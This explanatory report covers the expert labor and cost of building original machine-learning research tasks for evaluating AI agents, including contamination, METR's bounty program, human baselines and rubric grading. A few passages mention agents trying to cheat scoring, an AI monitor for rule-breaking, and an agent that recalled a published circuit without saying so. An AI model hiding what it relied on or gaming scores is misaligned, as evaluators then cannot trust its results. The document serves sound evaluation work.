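# The expert labor and cost of building original AI research tasks for testing AI systems

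## What an original research task consists of

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Research is largely experimental. A researcher changes the training data, the model or the training method, trains a model, measures the result and decides what to try next. AI companies and independent evaluators now test whether AI systems can do this work, since a system that can improve AI could help build its own successors faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat this ability as one to track in their safety policies.

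Evaluators usually test AI systems with a task suite, a set of problems whose results they combine into one measurement. An original task is a research problem written for such a suite, with no published solution at the time of writing. Writing one takes expert labor, and how that labor is divided depends on the task's parts.

These tasks test an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools by a program called a scaffold. The scaffold runs the model's text as commands on a computer, returns the output, and prompts the model for the next step, repeating this for days if necessary. *Bounty*, a call for tasks that the evaluation nonprofit METR has since replaced, describes the procedure. The evaluator starts a virtual machine, gives the agent a prompt that describes the task, lets it use the command line, and waits for it to submit. One complete attempt is called a run. The choice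 of scaffold can greatly affect the results. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past contests from the data science site Kaggle into tasks, and the model GPT-4o reached medal level in 8.7% of them with one scaffold and 0.8% with another.

In a research task, the agent has to make something, such as a trained model, and the evaluator measures how good it is. Unlike an exam question, the task usually has no single right answer.

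### Why evaluators want unsolved problems

Language models are trained on large collections of public text and code. If a task and its solution are in that collection, a model may score well by recalling the solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, each with the fix that a human programmer wrote. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set.

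Research findings can leak in the same way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together perform one function. When they asked the model directly about one well-known circuit, it listed the components and their published roles without running an experiment. But while working as an agent on the same circuit, it never mentioned recognizing it, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and still made mistakes, so anyone reading the transcripts could easily have missed the problem.

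It is harder to tell how much recall inflates scores, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. Chan and colleagues found no link between GPT-4o's familiarity with a Kaggle contest and its score there. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the contests came from, and the medal rate barely changed (8.4% against 8.5%). They don't claim that this will hold for later models. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, compares findings from before and after each model's training cutoff and reports no consistent advantage for the older ones. The agent running GPT-5 did better on the newer findings among hard tasks (31.0 against 22.6 out of 100) but far worse among medium ones (23.1 against 44.5). Such large differences in opposite directions seem to reflect small samples, so this is only weak evidence against inflation. In a more direct test, Haklay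 and colleagues mixed their agent's experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed about 70%, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance.

Evaluators can't tell how much of a good score on a published problem comes from recall. That is a problem for a measurement used in safety decisions, even though nobody has shown that recall always inflates scores by a large amount.

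Some defenses against known answers are cheaper than writing new problems. *MLS-Bench* (2026) switches off web search and includes in every task, as a baseline, the strongest known method its team could reproduce, so an agent that only retrieves that method is unlikely to beat the baseline. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) used recent work instead. They tested models on the ideas in 87 papers from May to September 2026, after screening for papers that a model could recall from the title. This protection lasts only until developers train the next models. Switching off the web makes the test less realistic, because real researchers read the literature. But leaving it on can expose answers, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) attributes part of the high scores of web-searching agents to answers that had leaked online. If nobody has publicly solved a problem,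 the agent can search freely without finding the solution.

### One task, from idea to use

Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research built a suite of eight original tasks and keep them all secret. They published the full instructions for a ninth task, which they left out of the suite.

The idea for the task comes from a common problem in building language models. Developers train these models on text from the web, much of it junk, and have to choose what to keep. The agent is given about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million tokens and put the documents in order. A fixed script then trains a small model, with about 33.5 million parameters, on that selection. The agent can change settings such as the learning rate, but not the script or the model's design.

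The task is hard partly because the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet each language counts for one ninth of the score. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The agent has to decide whether that is better than giving part of Zulu's share to Turkish. The pool is also full of menus, cookie notices and spam, while the text used for scoring is clean, so the agent needs a filter that works in nine languages and five scripts. Plenty of advice on filtering web text has been published, but there is no published answer for this pool, model and set of rules.

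The instructions cover all of this, including what happens when the 500-million-token limit falls in the middle of a document. The data come in three splits. The agent selects from the training pool, checks its progress on a validation set, and receives its final score on a test set it never sees. The test set is separate because an agent that makes dozens of attempts can end up fitting the quirks of the validation set. The validation and test sets each hold about 750,000 tokens per language, and neither contains near-duplicates of documents in the pool.

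The scoring code computes the trained model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each language it takes the average, over all test tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is the plain mean of the nine losses:

score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₉) / 9, where lower is better.

The task also has rules, most of which prevent shortcuts. The agent may delete lines or words, tidy whitespace and change capitals. It may use existing AI models to rank documents, but not to write, translate or paraphrase them. Without that last rule, an agent could have a strong model translate German pages into Zulu, and the result would depend more on the translator than on the choice of data.

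A loss means little by itself, so a task needs fixed points on its scale. The low one is the starting solution, a weak but working entry that the builders make; some papers, Jaffe and Sherburn's among them, call it a naive baseline. A high one can come from a reference solution, a strong entry by the builders that also proves the task is doable. Jaffe and Sherburn take theirs from people instead. A human baseline run is a timed, paid attempt by a qualified person, a baseliner, under conditions close to the agent's, and the best such attempt on each task becomes the high point:

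rescaled score = (agent − starting solution) / (best human − starting solution).

In a hypothetical task where the starting solution has a loss of 5.0 and the best human reaches 4.0, an agent that reaches 4.5 scores 0.5. An agent that beats the best human scores above 1. The builders want room for such scores so that the suite doesn't saturate, which happens when models do so well that it no longer separates them. Jaffe and Sherburn accept only tasks whose best achievable score is far beyond what experts reach.

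The last part is the computing budget. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor made for this kind of work. Only time when the processor is busy counts toward the 40 hours. A separate limit caps each run at 120 hours of clock time, including time spent thinking. Baseliners work under the same two limits.

Before a task enters the suite, its written specification must meet the builders' criteria. The builders then use trial runs during construction to find faults and judge difficulty. Agents try the task first, then a person tries to cheat the scoring and afterwards to solve the task honestly. The builders revise or discard tasks that fail. Experts attempt the remaining tasks, and then the builders freeze them.

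Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents when they run their tasks. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets results, while a second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. In a first exchange they print from the nine-language task, the model under test asks for a baseline with an equal share of data from each language and no filtering. The coding agent builds that selection, trains a model on it, scores it on both held-out sets and writes a report. The model under test then receives the nine validation losses and plans the next experiment.

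Some research tasks have no single metric to improve. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and had agents write the follow-up papers. About half of the 15 problems are exploratory tasks of this kind, such as finding out where a method stops working. A rubric, which is a list or tree of separately graded requirements, replaces the scoring code for these tasks. It covers the science and honest conduct, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The other parts are much the same: a direction, a list of what stays fixed, data, code, required outputs and computing resources.

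The problem in an original task must be new, but the solution doesn't have to be. Jaffe and Sherburn classified their human experts' final entries by how new the method was. In 72% of entries, the expert had combined published components mostly unchanged, and in another 20%, the expert had tuned an existing recipe.

### The cost model

These parts add up to a simple formula for the cost of a suite:

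cost = N × (D + G + H + T) + M × N × R × c + F

N is the number of tasks, M is the number of models tested, and R is the number of times each model runs each task. The other letters are amounts of money, averaged across tasks when they vary by task.

| Term | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| D | Design: idea, instructions, data, rules, starting solution, working environment | Once per task |
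| G | Reference solution and grading: scoring code or rubric, proof that the task is doable | Once per task |
| H | Human baseline runs | Once per task |
| T | Trial runs by agents and people during construction | Once per task |
| c | One agent run: processor time, model fees, and any grading that a judge must redo each time | Every run |
| F | Repair of faults that turn up later | Irregularly |

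Adding a task raises both products, while adding a model raises only the second. TasteVal has eight tasks and runs each model six times on each, so a new model means 48 more runs but no new design work or experts. A suite that stays useful through many model releases spreads its construction cost over all of them. If models saturate it, or its tasks leak onto the web, the builders have to pay the full construction cost again.

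Grading is partly a cost of building a task and partly a cost of running it. Scoring code is expensive to get right but usually cheap to run, whereas a rubric needs a judge for every submission. Lee and colleagues used another AI agent as the judge, and it took about 63 hours to grade 135 submissions.

Repair doesn't fit neatly into the formula, because one fault can force the builders to repeat work already counted under other terms. If someone finds a loophole in the rules after the experts have finished, the experts' attempts may no longer be comparable with the agents' runs, in which case the human baseline has to be redone and H counted again. This is a good reason to do the trial runs before the human baseline runs.

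### What novelty takes away

Most benchmarks reduce several of these costs by reusing existing work. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. Each came with a description, a dataset, a metric and a leaderboard of human results. The team still had to write grading code, and often had to make new data splits because Kaggle had not released the test data. But they did not need to invent problems or pay people to attempt them, because the competition hosts had already done both, offering an average of $25,974 in prizes per competition. Suites based on published papers make a similar saving. In *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, the human reference solution comes with the paper.

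An original task has no leaderboard and isn't based on an existing paper, so its builders don't know at first what a good score is or whether anyone can reach one within the budget. They find out by paying people to try the task, which makes H the hardest term to avoid, though some suites omit it.

Borrowed material saves less labor than it appears to when the work saved on D and G has to be done later as F, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of this benchmark, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The problem descriptions and tests came from programmers working with each other, who never meant them as self-contained exam questions. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the description never mentions.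 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models.

Task developers also have to check that a task is new and keep it from becoming public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a suite of programming tasks by experts, reports comparing each task with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets and having a language model review the closest pairs. METR told contributors to keep instructions and solutions off the public web and to turn off their ChatGPT history while they developed a task.

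A builder can save some of the work by making only part of the task new. Lee and colleagues give the agent a finished paper with its existing code and data, and only the direction of the follow-up and the conditions for success are original. Someone with inside knowledge of the paper has to supply both, so the team chose only papers for which it could recruit a first or last author.

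## Designing and implementing a task

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and implementing each of TasteVal's eight tasks, or about 240 hours in total. That is six weeks of full-time work for one person, which seems surprisingly little. The estimate may not cover everything a builder has to pay for.

### Idea and specification

An idea for a task costs little compared with the work of building it. In 2023 and 2024 METR ran a bounty program that paid outsiders for tasks in software, security, machine learning and other fields. For an idea, it offered a 10% chance of $200, worth $20 on average, and only if METR then turned the idea into a full specification. Anyone could enter. METR suggested looking for ideas in trial projects for job applicants, undergraduate coursework, data science contests and freelance jobs, ideally ones with no public solution.

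In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for their 175 tasks, which they set in a simulated software company. They began with a US Department of Labor database of occupations and looked for jobs with many workers and high pay. They drew the tasks from the database, their own work experience and brainstorming with language models.

An original research task needs a more carefully chosen idea, because the builder has to predict how far experts and future models will get with it. In a note published in January, METR researcher Thomas Kwa describes the target as mostly tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years (METR, 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their requirements down as six criteria.

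| Criterion | What a TasteVal task needs |
|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solution online, and no solution to a similar problem that scores well when someone simply copies it over |
| Saturation-resistant | A best achievable score far beyond expert performance |
| Realistic | A problem representative of research at the leading AI companies |
| Continuous | A score on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail |
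| Non-trivial expert scores | A person can get far beyond the starting solution within 40 hours on one H100 |
| Diverse | Together with the other tasks, coverage of many research topics |

It is hard to satisfy all of these requirements at once. Experts must be able to make a lot of progress in 40 hours on one processor, but far more progress must remain possible. For most tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn rely on a theoretical limit in the data. Text is partly unpredictable, for example, so even a perfect language model would have some loss, and a small model trained for a few hours stays well above that level. A researcher who knows the area has to judge how far away the limit is and whether a trick from a similar published problem would work here too. A good general programmer probably couldn't do this.

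The specification puts the idea on paper before anyone writes code. METR paid $200 for one that met its requirements. The author had to describe the following:

- what the task tests, and the prompt that the agent receives
- the files and outside resources that the agent can use
- the steps to a solution, with the hard ones marked
- the time or money a person would need to complete it
- the scoring method, and how long scoring takes if a person does it
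- any need for a human to supervise the run or play a part in it

METR promised feedback within a few days and advised authors to ask for it at least once per task, so that they could fix design problems before spending a lot of time on implementation. At TasteVal's first review gate, the builders likewise check the written specification against the six criteria before they implement anything.

Much of the writing concerns edge cases. The nine-language task that Jaffe and Sherburn published allows the agent to list the same document twice, cut one document into several pieces, or skip a language, but not to convert text from one script to another. A model that fails to load gets an infinite loss. The builders had to anticipate each of these points, which an agent might otherwise misread or exploit.

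### Environment and scoring code

The next step requires a software engineer. METR's contributors had to deliver a folder with a program that set up the virtual machine, fixed how much of the internet the agent could reach, and defined any easier or harder variants. The folder could also include scoring code. Contributors also supplied a step-by-step solution guide and at least five sample submissions of varying quality. They tested all this with Docker, a tool that packages software with everything it needs to run. One would-be contributor who knew Python but had never used Docker got stuck on the setup and asked for a video call. METR replied that it probably didn't have time to help.

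Research tasks in machine learning also need data and models. For the nine-language task, the builders had to collect the web text and train a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from scratch on a balanced sample of the languages. They shrank a published model, Qwen3-0.6B, to about a twentieth of its size and set up a fixed training script for it that left about ten settings open to the agent. Most of this is routine for a machine learning engineer, but a mistake in any part could spoil the task.

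Scoring code has to be fast and consistent. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks so that scoring has little random noise and typically takes under 10 minutes for the validation and test sets together. Speed matters because scoring uses some of the agent's 40 hours of processor time. The scoring script also checks whether a submission follows the rules that a program can check. For the other rules, the builders rely on the coding agent and on an AI monitor that reads every proposed experiment.

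Tasks with a clean measure of progress are easier to score but somewhat less realistic. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that problems at the leading AI companies rarely come with such a measure, and that researchers there usually have to build their own. Kwa describes a similar tradeoff at METR between making tasks realistic and varied and limiting the cost of implementing and running them. A builder with a limited budget will tend to choose problems that are easy to score.

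### Checks, revision and rejection

METR called quality assurance the main difficulty in judging the tasks people sent in. It worried that an agent would succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The scoring code might have a bug or reject a correct answer because of its format. The instructions might be ambiguous, a file might be missing, or the task might allow a shortcut that its author never noticed. The machine's location can also matter, since some websites treat visitors from cloud servers as bots.

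TasteVal's builders check for such faults at the remaining two gates. At the agent gate, they read preliminary agent runs for false positives, where a bad submission gets credit, and false negatives, where a good one doesn't. They also look for technical failures, broken rules and signs that models will soon saturate the task. Both people and AI systems try to cheat the scoring. If the builders revise a task, it has to pass the same review again.

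Task authors can easily miss ambiguities in their own instructions because they know what they meant. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for contributors, therefore asked for a tester who knew nothing about the task beyond its prompt. The tester had to be reasonably skilled in the field, which for a software task meant at least a few years of programming. The tester worked through the whole task with a timer, logged progress about every 30 minutes and answered review questions at the end.

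Testing a very long task in full is often impractical, so METR also accepted a shortened test. The tester read the instructions, explored the files, described an approach and worked through the task with hints or partial solutions, then estimated how long the full task would have taken. This saves many hours of skilled labor but doesn't measure the completion time directly.

Estimates of how long a task takes can be inaccurate. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a suite of tasks in banking, consulting and law, experts did 96 tasks that they had neither written nor reviewed. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the estimates averaged 1.70 hours, about a quarter too high. The experts also found a minor fault in 10% of the tasks.

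Some teams use more than one tester. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of 108 tasks on ordinary computer software, used an AI coding agent to write tests of the scoring. Two people independently completed every task, and several strong AI agents attempted it. The agents' attempts revealed solutions that the task's author hadn't expected. This much testing is practical when the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, but a second complete human check of a TasteVal task could take several more days.

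Enough tasks need rework or fail outright to affect the cost. In *Finch* (2025), which tests agents on finance and accounting spreadsheets, about 40% of the tasks needed at least one round of revision, and more than 20 tasks went through three or more. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of programming tasks, rejected about 25% of the tasks it reviewed. It ordered its reviews by cost, so that automatic checks removed the obvious failures before a person spent time on them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) used AI agents to turn recorded coding sessions into tasks and kept 242 of 338 candidates.

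### What the 30 hours may leave out

Jaffe and Sherburn's figure is an average for eight finished tasks, and they don't say how many tasks they discarded. If they had dropped a quarter of their tasks after doing all the work on them, the average would rise to 40 hours per finished task. That estimate is probably too high, because a task that fails at the specification gate has taken little work. But a task that fails after someone has spent days trying to solve it has taken nearly as much work as a finished one.

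The phrase "designing and implementing" also leaves unclear whether the 30 hours include the checks. They almost certainly don't include the work of the 24 experts who later attempted the tasks, which the builders paid for separately. They may also exclude work on the software that all eight tasks share: the coding agent's instructions, the two monitors, the program that answers questions about the coding agent's progress, and the safeguards that restart a run after a failure. Every 80 hours of work on this shared software would add 10 hours per task.

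Jaffe and Sherburn built all the tasks themselves, and both had earlier helped build MLE-bench. A researcher who had never built an evaluation would probably need more time.

Still, the figure is in line with others. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* cites over 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, a programming suite whose tasks come from the maintainers of software projects. Jaffe and Sherburn value their experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, 30 hours cost $3,570, and designing and implementing all eight tasks costs about $28,600.

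### What METR paid

From February 2024, METR offered a bounty for finished task implementations, based on how long the task would take a person. The base price was three times the cost of having someone do the task once. In METR's example, a task that takes an experienced software engineer 10 hours at $100 an hour costs $1,000 to do, so the implementation earned $3,000. A 50% bonus could raise that to $4,500 if, for instance, the task was on METR's priority list, needed no complicated setup and was unlikely to be in a model's training data. METR later simplified the terms to at least $300 for each hour the task would take a person, or at least $3,000 in this example.

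The contributor had to pay the tester out of this money. METR expected checking to be "a substantial fraction of the total labor" and let the two people divide the bounty as they liked. Suppose the tester also earns $100 an hour and needs 10 hours. One run then costs $1,000, a third of the base price, and leaves the contributor $2,000, or 20 hours' pay at the same rate. If the tester finds a serious fault and a new person has to test the repaired task from the beginning, the contributor is left with 10 hours' pay, and a third full run would leave nothing. The contributor therefore earns something from the base price only if the task passes at the first or second attempt, or if later checks can be much shorter.

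Paying by task length also works better for long tasks. METR reasoned that difficult tasks take more effort to develop and are more informative about an agent. But even for a short task, an author has to write instructions, build an environment and test the scoring. If building takes 30 hours, as it did for TasteVal, a 15-hour task pays the author and the tester $100 an hour each. With the same building time, a 5-hour task earns $1,500, of which the tester gets $500, leaving the author about $33 an hour.

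METR's bounty terms suit machine learning research poorly because they didn't count computing time. If a task takes a person 6 hours of thinking and 34 hours of waiting for models to train, the bounty is $1,800. After paying the tester, the task's author keeps $1,200, or $40 an hour for 30 hours of work. METR also paid less for repeated steps and for parts of a task that nobody had properly tested.

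Paying for tasks by how long they take a human also creates an awkward incentive. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes one task made in April 2024 for HCAST, a suite METR uses to measure AI progress. No baseliner completed it, so METR's estimate of its length rested mainly on the hours reported by the contributor's own tester. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if that number was higher. The contributor is sure that neither of them exaggerated, but distrusts the arrangement. METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one, which can't both be right.

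METR kept some control, since it decided on the final estimate and could run its own test. It paid out over $100,000, which at the base rate would buy about 330 hours of tasks, or 33 tasks of 10 hours each. According to METR's *Introduction* to its task guide, the program stopped taking new submissions in November 2024. METR gave no reason in *Pausing the Bounty*, but invited people to build tasks as contractors instead.

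### Hours per task in other suites

Other teams have reported their labor in person-hours, mostly for suites that test whether agents can use websites and office software. None of these suites consists of machine learning research tasks, but the hours give a rough idea of the work needed to build any agent task with its own environment and scoring.

*AgentSynth* (2025) compares the labor behind several earlier benchmarks with its own automatic method. It puts TheAgentCompany at 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, and OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, at 1,800 hours by nine computer science students for 412 tasks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, reports at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks, including the programs that grade the answers. For *OS-Omni* (2026), 30 graduate students made 300 tasks for computers, phones and the web in two months. They spent about 2,400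 hours writing the tasks and another 400 double-checking them.

*AgentSynth* prices this labor at from $2 an hour for workers in some low-income countries to $25 an hour for graduate students. At those rates, a TheAgentCompany task costs $34 to $425 and an OSWorld task about $9 to $110. The rates are too low to hire machine learning researchers, so the table below uses the $119 an hour from TasteVal.

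| Suite | Person-hours | Tasks | Hours per task | Cost per task at $119 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 1,800 | 412 | 4.4 | $520 |
| *Mind2Web 2* | at least 1,000 | 130 | at least 7.7 | at least $915 |
| *OS-Omni* | 2,800 | 300 | 9.3 | $1,111 |
| TheAgentCompany | 3,000 | 175 | 17.1 | $2,040 |
| TasteVal | about 240 | 8 | about 30 | $3,570 |

The dollar column shows what each team's hours would cost if the tasks required the kind of expert who attempts a TasteVal task. For the first four teams, this isn't what they actually spent, since students did much of the work. The hours aren't fully comparable either. For example, Xu and colleagues had to set up a simulated company, with internal websites and AI-driven coworkers for the agent to talk to, and it isn't clear how much of that work is included in the 3,000 hours.

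Even so, the table suggests that building time grows much more slowly than task length. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, a person needs about two minutes for the median OSWorld task, while the builders spent 4.4 hours on each, roughly 130 times as long. A TasteVal run can last up to 120 hours, and its builders report about 30 hours of building time. Much of the work seems to be the same for any task, however short. If so, by paying in proportion to length, METR overpaid for long tasks and underpaid for short ones, at least for the author's labor, since the tester's labor does grow with length.

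### Is task construction the bottleneck?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The paper that introduced it, on which Kwa was a main author, used only about 170 tasks. In the January note, Kwa explains that the team did the least work it could to get a solid result because "task construction and baselining were both super expensive". By then METR was running short of tasks longer than two hours. In an earlier reply to abstractapplic, Kwa said the human baseline runs cost over $150,000, not counting the bounty and supporting software, and regretted that there hadn't been time to build 170 high-quality private tasks.

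The contributor doesn't believe that making tasks can be METR's bottleneck. The contributor's HCAST task was about 20 hours long and took less than 20 hours to make. Most of the effort went into converting it to METR's format and recruiting and managing the tester, though some went into worrying about whether the whole arrangement was honest. The contributor would have made more tasks if METR had simplified those chores or taken them over, and thinks that plenty of amateur game designers would gladly build such puzzles for a couple of thousand dollars each.

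The two accounts appear to contradict each other because they mostly count different things. The contributor's figure covers only making the task. In a hypothetical case that fits the contributor's description, making the task takes 15 hours, formatting it and managing the tester take 20, and the tester works for 18. The total is 53 hours, or $5,300 at $100 an hour, which is close to the $6,000 that METR's base rate gives for a 20-hour task. A task that is easy to make can therefore still be expensive to buy. After buying the task, METR still needed a successful human baseline run, which it never got. Baseliners mostly had to stop at around eight hours, so they had little chance of finishing a task this long.

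The contributor also isn't a typical supplier, having built similar things as a hobby for about five years. Just making a research task like those in TasteVal would probably take longer, because a puzzle that someone can solve with a spreadsheet needs no graphics processor, training script or judgment about what a small language model can learn from 12 million tokens of Zulu.

Another limit is that amateur designers might supply many tasks without the range that METR wants. Under METR's original bounty announcement, a puzzle maker commented that half the difficulty would be getting used to the requirements and format, so the work would be more attractive as a series of similar tasks. METR was interested in at least 10, and perhaps 50 if they were varied enough, but expected to pay more like $1,000 for each additional one at that scale. An author does most of the work of learning the format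 once, but needs new ideas for each task to keep the series varied. METR would learn little more from 50 near-identical puzzles than from five.

The contributor seems to be right about the chores. People who build tasks under contract learn the format once and can leave recruiting testers to METR, so moving away from the open bounty would reduce them, whether or not that was the reason for the change.

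The remaining disagreement is mostly about scale. The $3,570 cost of designing and implementing one research task is modest compared with an expert's salary. At the same rate, 170 tasks would take 5,100 hours, about two and a half years of one person's working time, and cost around $607,000. METR can't have spent nearly that much on its 170 tasks, because many of them are far smaller than TasteVal's. But a suite of that size made up entirely of original research tasks would cost that much, excluding human baseline runs.

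## Reference solutions and grading

A builder can prepare the instructions, data and scoring code for an unsolved problem without knowing what a good result looks like. If an agent reduces the loss in the nine-language task from 5.0 to 4.4, that could be close to the best anyone can do, or it could be something a competent student might manage in an afternoon.

Builders can grade original research tasks in three ways. They can solve the task themselves and use their solution as the reference for a high score, which takes research time from someone who knows the field. They can write a rubric, which takes many hours from experts, plus a judge's time for every submission. Or they can set no maximum score and compare agents' results with those of skilled people, which is less work for the builders but means paying those people.

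### How a weak reference inflates scores

Builders who have a reference solution can rescale scores as Jaffe and Sherburn do, with that solution in place of the best human attempt:

normalized score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The formula also works for losses, where lower is better, because the minus signs cancel.

Suppose the starting solution has a loss of 5.0 and a strong reference solution reaches 4.0. An agent that reaches 4.4 scores (4.4 − 5.0) / (4.0 − 5.0) = 0.6. If the builders ran out of time and their reference solution only reached 4.5, the same agent would score (4.4 − 5.0) / (4.5 − 5.0) = 1.2. It would seem to have beaten a good solution when it actually fell well short of one. A careless starting solution can also inflate an agent's score. If that solution has a loss of 6.0, the agent scores 0.8 even against the strong reference.

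A weak reference raises all models' scores on a task by the same factor, so it doesn't distort comparisons between models on that task. Another agent with a loss of 4.7 scores 0.3 with the stronger reference and 0.6 with the weaker one, half the first agent's score each time. But a weak reference does distort claims about how close models are to experts, and it gives the task extra weight in a plain average. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the extra weight in their final-score measure by using a geometric mean, the eighth root of the product of the eight task scores. If one task's high point is only half as far from the starting solution as it should be, the final score rises by the same 9% for every model that beats the starting solution on that task.

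Some teams cap the scale. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 long engineering and research tasks and limits each score to between 0 and 1. The cap keeps one weak reference from dominating an average, but it also hides how weak the reference is, since an agent that would otherwise score 1.2 gets the same score as one that would score 3. The reference also affects which tasks are kept. Cole and colleagues reject a task in its current form if a frontier agent's average over three attempts gets two thirds of the way to the top of the scale. In the example above, the agent stays below that mark with the strong reference but easily passes it with the weak one, so the weak reference would lead the builders to throw out a task that was still hard.

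*MLS-Bench* instead gives the best published method that its team could reproduce a score of 0.5 rather than 1, which leaves room for better results. *JANUS* (2026), which tests a research agent on a 30-task version of the suite, explains that scores for metrics with no upper limit follow an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 at the best baseline and flattens out towards 1. Better results always raise the score, but eventually by less and less. *JANUS* also counts the tasks on which the agent beats every baseline. This count needs no scale, but weak baselines would inflate it too.

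### Finding the high point

To write a reference solution, the builders have to do the research themselves. If that takes 40 hours at $119 an hour, it costs $4,760, more than the $3,570 for designing and implementing a TasteVal task. They may also find faults in the task. But unlike typical contestants, they know exactly how the scoring works, and they can keep going after an agent's budget would have run out or stop as soon as they have a respectable result.

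Calculation can sometimes replace this work. Cole and colleagues call their high points ceilings and use five kinds:

| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Every chess puzzle solved |
| Estimated engineering limit | 6 | 95% of the gap to a graphics processor's theoretical speed limit closed |
| Margin beyond the best known result | 4 | A concrete design 0.37% cheaper than the best known one |
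| Model or reference solution | 8 | Most of the forecasting tasks |
| Target chosen by the task's authors | 2 | |

For 12 of the 26 tasks, nobody had to build a solution that reaches the ceiling. Estimating a ceiling takes expertise, but probably much less time than getting close to it. But Cole and colleagues warn that some of their ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others, so their scores aren't percentages of human ability. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 54.6%, and it is unclear how much of the remaining gap anyone could close.

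Where possible, the task authors also ran the closest public tools. None scored above 0.259, where the ceiling is 1. This suggests that an agent can't score well by copying existing tools, though it doesn't show that the ceilings are set correctly.

### PaperBench's rubrics

The best record of rubric labor is in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), an OpenAI benchmark that Sherburn also worked on. The agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, and has to replicate its experiments without using the original code. The rubrics are new, but the research problems are not, since the answers are in print and the original code is online for almost all of the papers.

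Each rubric is a tree that starts with a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The builders split it into narrower requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, from 69 in the shortest rubric to 1,963 in the longest.

The judge passes or fails each final requirement, and every branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. In a hypothetical rubric, a "method" branch has weight 3 and a "results" branch has weight 1. An agent that earns half the credit for the method and none for the results scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 37.5%.

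The rubric requirements cover whether the agent wrote correct code, whether the code ran, and whether the results match the paper. Only 566, about 7%, concern the results. The rest give partial credit for earlier steps. How much credit each step deserves is a matter of judgment, and Starace and colleagues accept that other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric, and the team reviewed it internally over several rounds. One author of each replicated paper then checked its rubric under a formal agreement and resolved ambiguities, and the clarifications went into an addendum for the agent. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. A rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of work on average, spread over multiple weeks from first reading to final approval. This was the most time-consuming part of building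 the benchmark, and the team found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics.

If "many tens" of hours means 40 to 80 per rubric, the 20 rubrics took 800 to 1,600 hours. At $119 an hour, that is $4,760 to $9,520 per paper and roughly $95,000 to $190,000 in total. Even 40 hours for one rubric is more than the 30 hours that Jaffe and Sherburn report for designing and implementing a whole task. PaperBench's rubrics describe finished work, but for an unsolved problem, the expert has to decide what success would look like without a paper to work from.

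### From expert graders to a model judge

Someone also has to apply the rubric to every submission. In early experiments, Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one. For their cost comparison, they assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per submission. They ran each model three times on each of the 20 papers, so grading a single model by hand would have cost about $72,000.

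PaperBench uses a language model as the judge, which grades one requirement at a time with the paper and the rubric for context. If the submission is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ones. It writes out what it expected and what it found before it decides. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading costs about $66 per submission because the judge reads around 50 million tokens. Grading one model's 60 submissions costs about $4,000.

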